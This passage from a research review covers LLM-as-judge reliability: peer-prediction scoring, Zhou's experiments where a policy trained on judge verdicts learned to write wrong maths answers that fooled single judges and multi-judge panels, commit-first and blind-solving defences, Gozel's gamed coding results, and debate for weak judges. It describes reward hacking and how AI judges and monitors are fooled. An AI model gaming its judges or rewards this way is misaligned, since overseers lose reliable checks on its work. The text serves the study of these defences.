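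A judge with a good impression should put the chance that the other judge also has one at two in three. A judge with a bad impression can be certain that the other's is good. The designer knows this, so each report amounts to a forecast of the other report. A scoring rule that rewards accurate forecasts gives these scores:

| | Other judge reports good | Other judge reports bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge reports good** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
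| **Judge reports bad** | 1 | −1 |

If the other judge is honest, a judge with a good impression expects 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 for reporting it and 1/3 for reporting a bad one. A judge with a bad impression expects 1 for honesty and 7/9 for lying. Honesty is worth 2/9 more in both cases. The designer then deducts whatever the judges gain from accepting and sets an unlimited penalty for any decision other than the prescribed one.

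Bergemann and colleagues prove that rewards of this form can bring about any behaviour the agents are capable of, under these conditions:

- There are at least two agents, and each has a finite number of possible "types" (combinations of preferences, abilities and beliefs).
- Different types of the same agent hold different beliefs about the other agents, and the designer knows which beliefs belong to which type.
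- Rewards are free and unlimited, so the designer can make the score for honesty outweigh anything an agent might gain by lying.

They present the result as a benchmark, and real training falls well short of it. Rewards in training can be any size, since they are only numbers, but their effect is limited. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, so multiplying every reward by a thousand changes nothing. Knowing what each type of model believes about the others is even harder.

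The proof also shows only that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by lying while the others are honest. Other equilibria may exist. In the example, suppose one judge reports a good impression and the other a bad one, whatever they see. The table shows that neither can do better by switching, yet their reports contain no information and they reject every answer. Judges might also cooperate to raise one another's scores. Olckers (2022), in *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms*, a survey of schemes in which competitors help choose the winner, notes that most models of these schemes assume participants care only about their own prize. This assumption may not hold for several copies of one language model.

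Shared errors make a vote less valuable, but peer scoring needs the judges' impressions to be correlated, because otherwise one judge's report would carry no information about another's. However, peer scoring only gives judges a reason to report what they believe, so if they all mistake a wrong answer for a correct one, it will reward them for accepting it.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tested peer scoring on models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters, and found that the method could tell better models from worse ones and resist deception. Bergemann and colleagues describe an "expert" model that estimates how likely one model's answer is, given another's. The designer doesn't need to know the models' beliefs. Training on answers ranked by these scores restored most of the accuracy a model had lost when researchers fine-tuned it to deceive. Peer scoring worked better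 when the models it scored were larger relative to the expert, which is encouraging for cases where the only available judge is weaker than the policy.

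## Self-play on school mathematics: a panel fails, answering first works

Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* tested a panel under the training pressure that those fixed tests left out. A policy trained on its own verdicts learned to write wrong answers that judges from two other companies also accepted, and a panel of all three judges accepted more than half of them. A change to the judging procedure stopped nearly all of them, at least on problems the judge could solve.

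### The training loop and the hidden key

The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. In the main experiment, the policy was Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Each round of training had four steps.

1. The policy answered 128 questions, four times each.
2. The same model, prompted as a strict grader, scored each answer from 0 to 1 without an answer key. A score of 0.5 or more counted as acceptance.
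3. For each question, the software paired an answer that the judge had accepted with one that it had rejected.
4. An algorithm called direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusted the policy's weights to make the accepted answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

Each run had two rounds, with at most 96 weight updates in each. Zhou then checked the policy's answers to 1,319 other questions against GSM8K's answer key. The key never appeared in a prompt or affected a reward, so the policy could not learn to satisfy it. Zhou calls this check a hidden-anchor audit.

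Zhou also switched off the policy's reasoning and made the policy return a final answer and brief working in a fixed format. It got only about 20% of the questions right, while the same model solves about 93% of them when it can reason.

### What the audit found

Over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%.

In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded answers using the answer key instead of the judge. The inflation disappeared, so the judge's verdicts had caused it, not DPO. But accuracy didn't rise in the control either. With reasoning switched off and so little training, even a perfect reward could not make this policy better at mathematics, so the flat accuracy isn't evidence that the judge held the policy back. The evidence of reward hacking is the 22-point rise in the pass rate.

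The gap formula from the first section shows how bad the judge had become. It comes from splitting the accepted answers into correct and wrong ones. If *a* is the share of answers that are correct, *t* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *f* its false-positive rate, then

pass rate = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*,

and subtracting *a* gives the gap. With *a* at 20%, the ceiling of 1 − *a* is 80 points. The gap was already 52 points before training, and it reached 74 afterwards. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, it must have accepted at least 92.5% of the wrong ones to pass 94% overall.

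The ceiling also explains why Zhou switched off reasoning. If a policy is right 93% of the time, the gap can be at most 7 points.

Larger models did not solve the problem. Zhou repeated the loop with four sizes of Qwen3, each judging itself, and audited them on a sample of 128 questions, slightly easier than the full set.

| Policy and judge | Accuracy after training | Pass rate after training | Gap (points) | Ceiling (points) |
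|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.9% | 79.4% | 64 | 84 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.9% | 90.9% | 61 | 70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1% | 95.1% | 62 | 67 |
| Qwen3-14B | 39.1% | 92.2% | 53 | 61 |

The 14B model had the smallest gap, but only because it got more questions right. Its gap was 87% of the ceiling, the same share as for the 4B model.

### How the panel failed

Zhou gave the trained policy's answers to two judges that were not used in its training, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, the false-positive rates were 90.6% for Qwen, 56.8% for Llama and 91.8% for Gemma. Gemma's rate was 76% before the policy was trained.

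A panel that required all three judges to accept an answer passed 55.2% of the wrong answers, or 581. If the judges had erred independently, it would have passed about 47% (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918), or about 497. All 581 answers were whole numbers that differed from the answer key, so whether they were wrong was not a matter of interpretation.

Shared errors account for only eight points of that figure. The panel failed mainly because the policy had fooled each judge separately. Even if their errors had been independent, judges with the same error rates would have passed almost half of the wrong answers. The panel was little stricter than Llama alone, since adding Qwen and Gemma reduced the share of wrong answers passed by less than two points. This was also the panel's best run, and the average over three runs was 65%.

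Training produced much of the agreement among the judges. All three accepted 255 answers that they had not all accepted before, including 117 that none of them had accepted.

A panel helped more where no policy had trained against a judge. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write programs for 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and checked them with hidden unit tests. The strictest of three judges accepted 25.7% of the wrong programs. Requiring all three to accept a program lowered that to 16.4%, which was still 2.4 times the rate expected if the judges' errors were independent.

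Replacing the judge instead of adding to it helped somewhat. When the Qwen policy trained against a Llama judge, the final gap was 40 points, compared with 74 when it judged itself. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across 37 models and nine benchmarks, including GSM8K. It measured how much a model's accuracy improves when a judge discards the answers it marks as wrong. The gain was largest when writer and judge came from different families and smallest when a model judged itself. More capable judges were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. But the paper tested judges on fixed answers, not on answers from a model trained against them. The 40-point gap after such training shows that a judge from another family is better than self-judging but still not safe.

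Zhou then used the strict panel as the reward. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and its discrimination fell from 36 points to 6. A separate Qwen3-14B judge, which had no part in the reward, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%. Accuracy did not change. The policy had learned to write answers that were more convincing to judges in general.

### Why counting votes differently doesn't help

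Zhou argues that no ordinary way of combining such judges avoids this. Zhou assumes that some wrong answers look more plausible than others, and that a more plausible one is at least as likely to get past each judge. A combining rule is monotone if an extra vote to accept never turns the panel's acceptance into a rejection. Majority votes, plain averages and unanimity are all monotone.

Making an answer more plausible therefore never lowers the panel's chance of accepting it, just as it never lowers any single judge's. Any sensible rule also accepts an answer that every judge accepts. If the judges decide independently at a given level of plausibility, the panel's chance of accepting is at least the product of the judges' chances, so it approaches 100% as all of theirs do.

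In an invented example, half of a policy's wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of them. The other half look clumsy, and each judge accepts 10%. A panel that must be unanimous passes 72.9% of the convincing answers and 0.1% of the clumsy ones, or 36.5% overall. Because each judge accepts half of all the wrong answers, assuming independence would give an estimate of only 12.5%. If the policy learns to write only convincing wrong answers, the panel passes 72.9% of them, even though the judges haven't changed.

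Zhou assumes that the rule is monotone, but the product bound only requires it to accept whenever all the judges do. The bound therefore also covers the rule Coste and colleagues tested, which averages the judges' scores and subtracts a penalty for disagreement. That rule isn't monotone, because raising one judge's score can increase the disagreement and lower the total. But when an answer fools every judge equally, the judges don't disagree, so the penalty is zero.

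The assumption that the judges all respond to the same kind of plausibility has decent support. On the hacked answers, correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.29 to 0.38, close to the 0.39 that Kohli measured on a different task. Outside mathematics, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 mistakes that a specialised judging model made on health questions. Three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. The judges' errors therefore have a large shared component, but the judges also differ.

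The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that a policy can find answers that every judge is nearly certain to accept, which the proof doesn't establish. After training against the panel, the policy got 73% of its wrong answers through, which is high but well short of 100%. Two rounds of training are too few to tell whether the figure would keep rising. A strict panel could also resist the policy if one member rejected wrong answers however plausible they looked. That judge would need some information about the right answer, which Zhou's successful defence supplies.

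### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself did not work. Zhou's ordinary prompt already included that instruction. A stronger prompt told the judge to solve the problem before scoring and to reject the answer if unsure, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in the 128-question sample.

In commit-first judging, the judge must write "My answer:" and its own answer before making any comparison. The system accepts the policy's answer only if the two answers match. With this rule, the same Qwen3-4B judge accepted 1.2% of roughly 90 wrong answers, or about one, even though the policy's answer was in view throughout. With Llama as the judge, discrimination rose from 8 points to 91.

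Blind solving also hides the policy's answer from the judge until the judge has solved the problem. On the full set of 1,319 questions, a blind judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. Training the policy against the ordinary judge did not change these figures.

A simple bound explains why. Suppose the correct answer is 15 and the policy writes 12. A blind judge accepts 12 only if it also arrives at 12, so it can accept a wrong answer only when it has made a mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate. If *s* is the share of questions that the judge solves correctly,

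gap ≤ (1 − *a*) × (1 − *s*).

With *a* at 0.20 and *s* at 0.93, the gap can't exceed 5.6 points, compared with a ceiling of 80 for the ordinary judge. The real gap is smaller, because the policy and the judge must make the same mistake. A more persuasive policy can't raise this limit, since the judge's answer doesn't depend on what the policy writes. The policy could still learn to reproduce the judge's mistakes and move closer to the limit. Strictly, *s* should be the judge's accuracy on the questions the policy gets wrong, which may be harder than average.

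Commit-first judging has no such guarantee, because a judge that can see the policy's answer may copy it. Zhou uses the bound to detect copying. A judge solving independently with a 7% error rate could not have accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou calculates that the judge must have taken at least 1.2 bits of information from the policy's answer.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, also found that models can misjudge answers to problems they can solve. Asked to choose the better of two answers, the models chose wrongly on 14% to 37% of these problems, where guessing would give 50%. For Qwen2.5-7B the rate was 37.3%. Training it to write its own solution first, with a reward for that solution alone, raised the rate to 44.5%. Rewarding both the solution and the verdict lowered it to 21.1%. A judge can evidently write a correct solution and then give a verdict that doesn't follow from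 it. Zhou's rule prevents this because the judge gives no separate verdict.

### Blind solving as the reward

Zhou next used the blind judge's verdict as the training reward. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the audit sample. Under the ordinary reward, the false-positive rate on the same sample had risen from 65% to 89%. Accuracy stayed flat, as it had when Zhou based the reward on the answer key.

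A replication used Gemma-3-12B as both policy and ordinary judge, with five random seeds. In three runs, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, and its false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. The answers also became longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%.

The other two runs showed no reward hacking. Their pass rates fell by about five points and one point, and neither change was statistically significant. Only the seed differed, so whether the policy found the weakness depended on chance. This is plausible on Lyu and colleagues' account, in which training can reinforce a flaw only after the policy happens to produce it.

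Zhou also trained Gemma on the verdicts of a blind Qwen3-4B judge, using three of the five seeds. The judge's false-positive rate stayed near 0.5% in all three runs. One of those seeds had not led to hacking under the ordinary judge, so only two of the runs show the new reward preventing hacking. In a more direct comparison, Qwen3-4B judged the same wrong answers from two hacked runs both ways. It accepted 62% and 64% of them as an ordinary judge, and 0.5% and 1% as a blind solver.

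### How much is due to answering first

Zhou attributes the improvement to the judge committing to an answer first, but the blind judge was also allowed more reasoning. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and its output format put the score before the explanation. In the Gemma replication, the blind judge had 2,048 tokens and could reason before answering.

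This matters because Qwen3-4B's accuracy depends heavily on reasoning. If the judge that Zhou told to recompute had a 256-token cap, it may have solved few of the problems correctly. An accuracy of 30%, like the policy's on the same sample, would put the bound at 70%, and a false-positive rate of 71.9% would barely exceed it. The experiment therefore doesn't cleanly separate the benefit of answering first from that of reasoning at length.

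It also gave the judge an advantage that a developer may not have. The policy was weak only because Zhou had stopped it from reasoning, so the same model made an excellent judge when allowed to reason. A developer training a model on problems at the edge of its ability can give the judge more time than the policy, but probably can't turn a model that solves 20% of the problems into one that solves 93%.

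Zhou's programming experiment is a better guide to that situation. It used best-of-N selection without training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of the 120 problems and could reason at length while doing so. The judges had 12,288 tokens for a verdict and 24,576 for a solution of their own. When Qwen3-1.7B was also the judge, increasing the number of candidates from one to 16 widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 20 points to 59. The share of selected programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

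Having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap for an 8B judge from 38 points to 23. For the 1.7B judge, it increased the gap from 59 points to 64, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. A 14B judge that committed first did no better than the 8B one. Making the judges write a complete, runnable program instead of an outline gave similar results. The remaining 23-point gap may be partly due to the difficulty of matching programs, since two correct programs can look different.

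When a judge did not first commit to its own answer, its verdicts depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On these same programs, changing the instructions from strict to lenient moved a Llama judge from passing 11 points too few to passing 72 points too many.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested the defence on stronger models and four small Python tasks. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and has published the run records and hidden tests so others can check the results.

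Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs in each of twelve rounds, and the next round started from the two with the highest scores. Half of the score came from unit tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the programs using a standard template. A second set of tests, hidden from the search, checked whether the programs were correct. Gozel counted a program as gamed if it scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

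One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. The winning program also merged the interval from 1 to 2 with the interval from 3 to 4, which do not touch. No visible test covered this case. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs were gamed. The judge cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks. With commit-first judging, the number fell to zero in both runs.

On a task that involved reading durations from text, the defence increased the number of gamed programs from 37 and 41 under the ordinary judge to 50 and 75. Opus's own solution accepted badly formed durations, so programs with the same fault matched it. In one run, the final programs scored 0.667 on the hidden tests, the same as the judge's solution, while the evaluator gave them 0.99. The other run recovered to 0.958. The remaining two tasks were so easy for Sonnet that no gap could open between the evaluator's scores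 and the hidden test scores.

Gozel recommends having a prospective judge solve the task a few times and checking its solutions against hidden tests, which costs pennies. Opus failed the duration task in all three attempts, which fits the result. But it solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, and a commit-first judge writes one solution per run. At that rate, the chance of a correct solution in both runs would be about one in nine, so the perfect result on intervals may be partly luck.

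A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved the interval task three times out of three. When it served as an ordinary judge, only 4 of 96 programs gamed it. This is the best evidence against treating Zhou's panel argument as universal, because the two judges clearly did not find the same errors plausible. A strict panel containing Haiku might have resisted gaming on this task. But Haiku's result comes from a single run, and Gozel did not test a panel.

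Commit-first judging isn't yet common. Gozel examined the default judging templates in eight widely used evaluation toolkits and found 24 where it would make sense. None of the 24 used it, and nine had the judge reason step by step with the candidate answer already in view, much like the instruction that failed in Zhou's experiment.

### Longer training

Zhou's runs had fewer than 200 weight updates, too few to show whether the blind reward stays safe. A related method broke down later than that. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, sampled 32 answers to each question and rewarded those that agreed with the most common one. At first, the policy improved about as fast as one trained on true answers. On the hardest of three training sets, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while agreement rose sharply. The policy had learned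 to give nearly the same final answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar policy that correctly worked out 68.4 grams for a chemistry problem but gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 for an unrelated physics problem.

That kind of collapse can happen only if the target changes with the policy. A separate judge with fixed weights, such as Qwen3-4B in the Gemma runs, would still answer 68.4, and a policy that always wrote 0 would get almost no reward. The remaining danger is that the policy converges on the judge's mistakes, as Gozel observed.

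Those mistakes may do more harm if they follow a common pattern. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared the weight updates that a policy would receive from majority-vote rewards and from true answers. The updates pointed in almost exactly the same direction, even though many of the majority answers were wrong. Less than 1% of the change in the policy's answer to a question comes from that question itself, so errors peculiar to single questions mostly cancel out across a batch. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the true rewards also left the direction intact, but reversing the same share by a rule that penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones changed it.

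This suggests another advantage of making the judge answer first. A judge that solves arithmetic problems will tend to make a different mistake on each one, whereas a judge that rates plausibility rewards the same kind of answer every time. But Wilson and colleagues did not test a blind judge, and their result concerns individual updates. Over a whole run, training on true answers still gave better results. Errors from a misconception that recurs across many tasks would also not cancel out.

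### Work without a single right answer

A judge can easily check whether its own answer matches the one it is grading when the answer is a whole number. If it wrote its own college essay before grading a student's, the two would never match, however good both were.

A looser version, in which the judge only consults its own answer, could do harm. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested judges with and without a reference answer. On 500 pairs, the reference raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on good items and on bad ones) from 0.645 to 0.919. On 310 summaries, where many versions would be acceptable, the reference led the judge to mark more correct sentences as errors. This increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods, so the harm is less certain than the benefit. But a commit-first judge's reference would be its own summary, which is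 likely to be worse than an expert's.

Zhou suggests that judges of open-ended work could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead of an answer, but leaves this for future research. Zhou also names debate as a separate, complementary remedy, because a second model that argues against an answer can expose its error.

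## A critic to help a weaker judge on code and logic

Commit-first judging works only when the judge can solve the problem, because the judge compares the policy's answer with its own. Debate might help a judge that can't. A second model, the critic, looks for a flaw in the answer, and the judge then has to check only that flaw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with five judges. The weakest could solve only one in eight of the problems it judged.

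### The original proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that a human judge can't settle alone. Two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each debater for winning this zero-sum game.

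The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, honesty is the best strategy, because the opponent will expose anything false. In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of these points but can follow each one.

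A short debate can settle a question whose full answer would be very long, because the debaters pursue only the point they disagree about. Suppose Alice says that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are really 168. Bob asks her to count the primes in the lower and upper halves of the range separately. Her two counts must add up to 170, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half she has miscounted and asks her to split it again. After about ten halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge can find that Alice is wrong with only some addition and that one easy test.

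Irving and colleagues generalise this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time can check one model's answers to problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which researchers believe is much larger. Real debaters don't play perfectly, so they treat the claim about lies as something to test. Their experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. A small classifier that saw six random pixels named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one chose the six pixels, three each, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

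Irving and colleagues intended debate for training. Once a model has learned to give answers that survive attack, it can answer without an opponent or a judge. Their rules let both debaters give the same answer, so that neither has to lie, but allow only one to win. If both could win, the debaters could collude on consistent but false statements, and neither would have a reason to expose the other.

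### Mixed results up to 2024

The clearest early gains came from experiments in which the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and model judges 76%. The figures were 78% and 54% after consultancy, where one model argues alone, and 60% and 48% without any help. Part of the benefit came from debaters quoting the hidden text, and the benefit shrank when the judge could read the text too. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, code and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers chose the consultant's side at random, but the gains were smaller outside reading comprehension. Random assignment favours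 debate, because it makes the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained the debaters, as the original proposal intended. The debaters were an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the judge was a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo that saw only the parts of a story that the debaters quoted. Training the model to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training it to persuade the judge as a lone consultant did not improve accuracy. Refutation seems to have contributed little, since the judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading arguments for both sides from consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before, which may have helped the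 judge more than their rebuttals did.

### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues had a strong model, the proposer, write an answer to a problem. A second copy of the same model, the critic, decided whether it agreed with the answer and gave its reasons. The two then made two rounds of speeches, writing at the same time in each round. A weaker model, the judge, read the problem, the answer and the whole exchange, with only the answer key hidden from it, and decided whether the answer was correct.

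The baseline was a form of consultancy in which the proposer defended its own answer for two rounds without a critic. This is a fairer comparison than consultancy with an assigned side. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, an earlier New York University project that assigned sides stopped after two pilots, chiefly because its models argued poorly for wrong answers to easy questions.

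The tasks were 976 programming contest problems, with hidden tests as the ground truth, and 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The answer counts only if every cell is right.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, because accuracy can overstate the skill of a judge that accepts nearly everything. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores. One covers correct answers, as described earlier. The other covers wrong answers, and combines the share of the judge's rejections that are right with the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If 61% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 61%. Its F1 score is 0.76 for correct answers but 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.38.

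### Where the critic helped

Debate beat consultancy on three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference on the other two.

| Debater / judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | 14.0 | 61% → 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | 14.0 | 49% → 22% |
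| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | 15.7 | 70% → 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | 1.4 | 42% → 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 38% → 43% |

The paper reports false positives as a share of all verdicts, and this share fell by 7 to 10 points on the three pairs that gained. The last column of the table converts it to the approximate share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, which fell by 23 to 28 points. The judges still accepted nearly all correct answers. A developer would want this improvement in a reward, since accepting a wrong answer reinforces it.

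The Qwen gain on code depends partly on the judge's prompt. The original prompt included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and to test the program itself. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, the judge's score under consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while its score under debate hardly changed. The gain fell to 7.3 points, which they treat as the more reliable estimate. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with a simpler prompt, so those gains may be too high as well.

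Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because a proposer's defence can make the judge accept more wrong answers. On the puzzles, Opus 4.5 accepted about 41% of wrong answers when it saw the answer alone, 70% after reading the proposer's defence, and 47% after a debate. Debate therefore slightly raised the false-positive rate compared with judging alone. The judge still became more accurate overall, because the share of correct answers it rejected fell from about 35% to about 1%. But for a developer trying to stop a policy from passing off wrong answers, this result is less useful than the comparison with consultancy suggests. On code, debate did reduce the share of wrong answers that the Qwen judge accepted, from about 65% when judging alone to 33%.

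A critic helps a better judge less. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the larger judge did much better without help. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no significant difference to the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's score by 5.6 points, so the extra computation does not explain the critic's effect.

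### When a judge can use a critic

Elasky and colleagues infer that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

The evidence that the critic must be better comes from comparing its decisions to agree or disagree with the judge's verdicts. All figures below are macro-F1 scores, and the critic's are calculated from the paper's counts of its right and wrong decisions.

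| Debater / judge | Judge alone | Critic | Judge after reading the critic's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was 12 to 20 points better than the judge, and the judge rose to about the critic's level. In the other two, the critic had little or nothing to add. All the debaters were better at checking answers than at writing them, including those in the pairs that gained nothing, so that advantage alone doesn't predict whether a pair will gain.

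To see whether judges checked the critic's claims, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict. In the three pairs that gained, the judge did some checking of its own in 91% to 100% of debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and in 16% of cases when it read only the critic's opening. The Qwen3-4B judge's rates in the same three settings were 67%, 53% and 25%. All these rates are approximate, because each comes from 51 to 89 transcripts and no person checked Opus's labels.

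In one programming problem, a critic helped the judge catch a faulty program. The task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total of subtree sizes, where a node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. The proposer's program treated a total as too small only if it was smaller than the number of nodes. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs, found no error and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the true minimum is higher. With three nodes, for example, the smallest possible total is 5 (3 + 1 + 1), but the program would try to build a tree with a total of 3. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, traced such an input and rejected the program.

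On another problem, the critic gave the gpt-oss judge a correct objection, but the judge failed to use it. The program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right output was 1. The critic named this input, though it misstated what the program would print. The judge then wrote a table of checks in which the program handled 0 as a special case and printed 1. The program contained no such special case, but the judge accepted it with a stated confidence of 0.99.

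Critics made mistakes too, mostly by endorsing wrong answers. They objected to correct answers in at most 1.7% of all cases on the puzzles and in 3.0% to 10.7% on code. In one code case, the critic traced a correct program but didn't decrease a counter after each step, so it concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the omission, the critic repeated the faulty trace. A judge that can't run the program could easily believe such an objection. These critics weren't trained to win debates, so the experiment doesn't show how often a critic would invent false objections if it were rewarded for them.

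The two conditions are plausible, but the evidence can't separate their effects, because both held in the same three pairs and both failed in the same two. The successful pairs were also the most capable, and two of them worked on puzzles while both unsuccessful pairs worked on code. The table of scores also raises doubt about whether the judge is needed, since a developer could use the critic's decision as the label if the judge ends up about as accurate as the critic. The judge is worth keeping mainly if the critic might mislead it, and this experiment gave the critic no reason to do so.

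### One critique was enough

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three pairs that gained, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they read the full debate or only the answer and this opening. Neither version had a significantly higher macro-F1. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, the later speeches changed 104 verdicts from reject to accept and 28 the other way, without making the judge more accurate overall.

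The shorter version is also cheaper. On code, the larger Qwen pair cost an estimated 2 cents or so per problem with only an opening and 6 cents with a full debate. On the puzzles, the estimates for the Opus pair were 76 cents with only an opening and $1.55 with a full debate. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest labelling answers with a simpler procedure of one answer, one critique and one verdict. They limit this conclusion to models that have not trained on debates, since training might teach debaters to make better use of later rounds. Arnesen's results with trained debaters give little support to that possibility, because the judge was just as accurate after one round as after two.

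### Objections and later results

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as the paper acknowledges. *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (Elasky and Nakasako, 2026), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. On one set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of wrong answers after a debate, against 30% when they saw the answers alone. Elasky and colleagues later attributed this to faulty tasks. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day, but its test counted one day too few. A judge that accepted a sensible solution to such a task would have counted as fooled. Choosing cleaner tasks was reasonable, but the researchers did so after seeing a negative result,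 so a repeat by another group would be valuable.

A reader of the online post that accompanied *When does debate help a weak judge?*, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, also objected that macro-F1 favours a judge that accepts and rejects in more equal numbers, even if it guesses. Elasky and colleagues replied with figures for the larger Qwen pair on code, where the judge accepted 79% of answers under debate and 86% under consultancy. Judges that guessed at those rates would have macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, whereas the measured difference was 14 points. Plain accuracy also rose by 8 to 11 points in the three successful pairs, and discrimination by 26 to 29 points, so the objection doesn't explain away the result.

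An update to the post on 7 June 2026 added olympiad mathematics for three of the pairs. By its count, debate beat consultancy in five of the eight combinations of models and tasks. The new successes were on mathematics, with the larger Qwen pair (0.69 against 0.54) and gpt-oss (0.75 against 0.68). But the gpt-oss judge also scored 0.75 when it saw the answer alone, so the critic only made up for the harm done by the proposer's defence. Mathematics is also a doubtful test of debate when only the final answer counts. In the first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues said that models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps. A critic that finds a bad step therefore hasn't shown that the answer is wrong.

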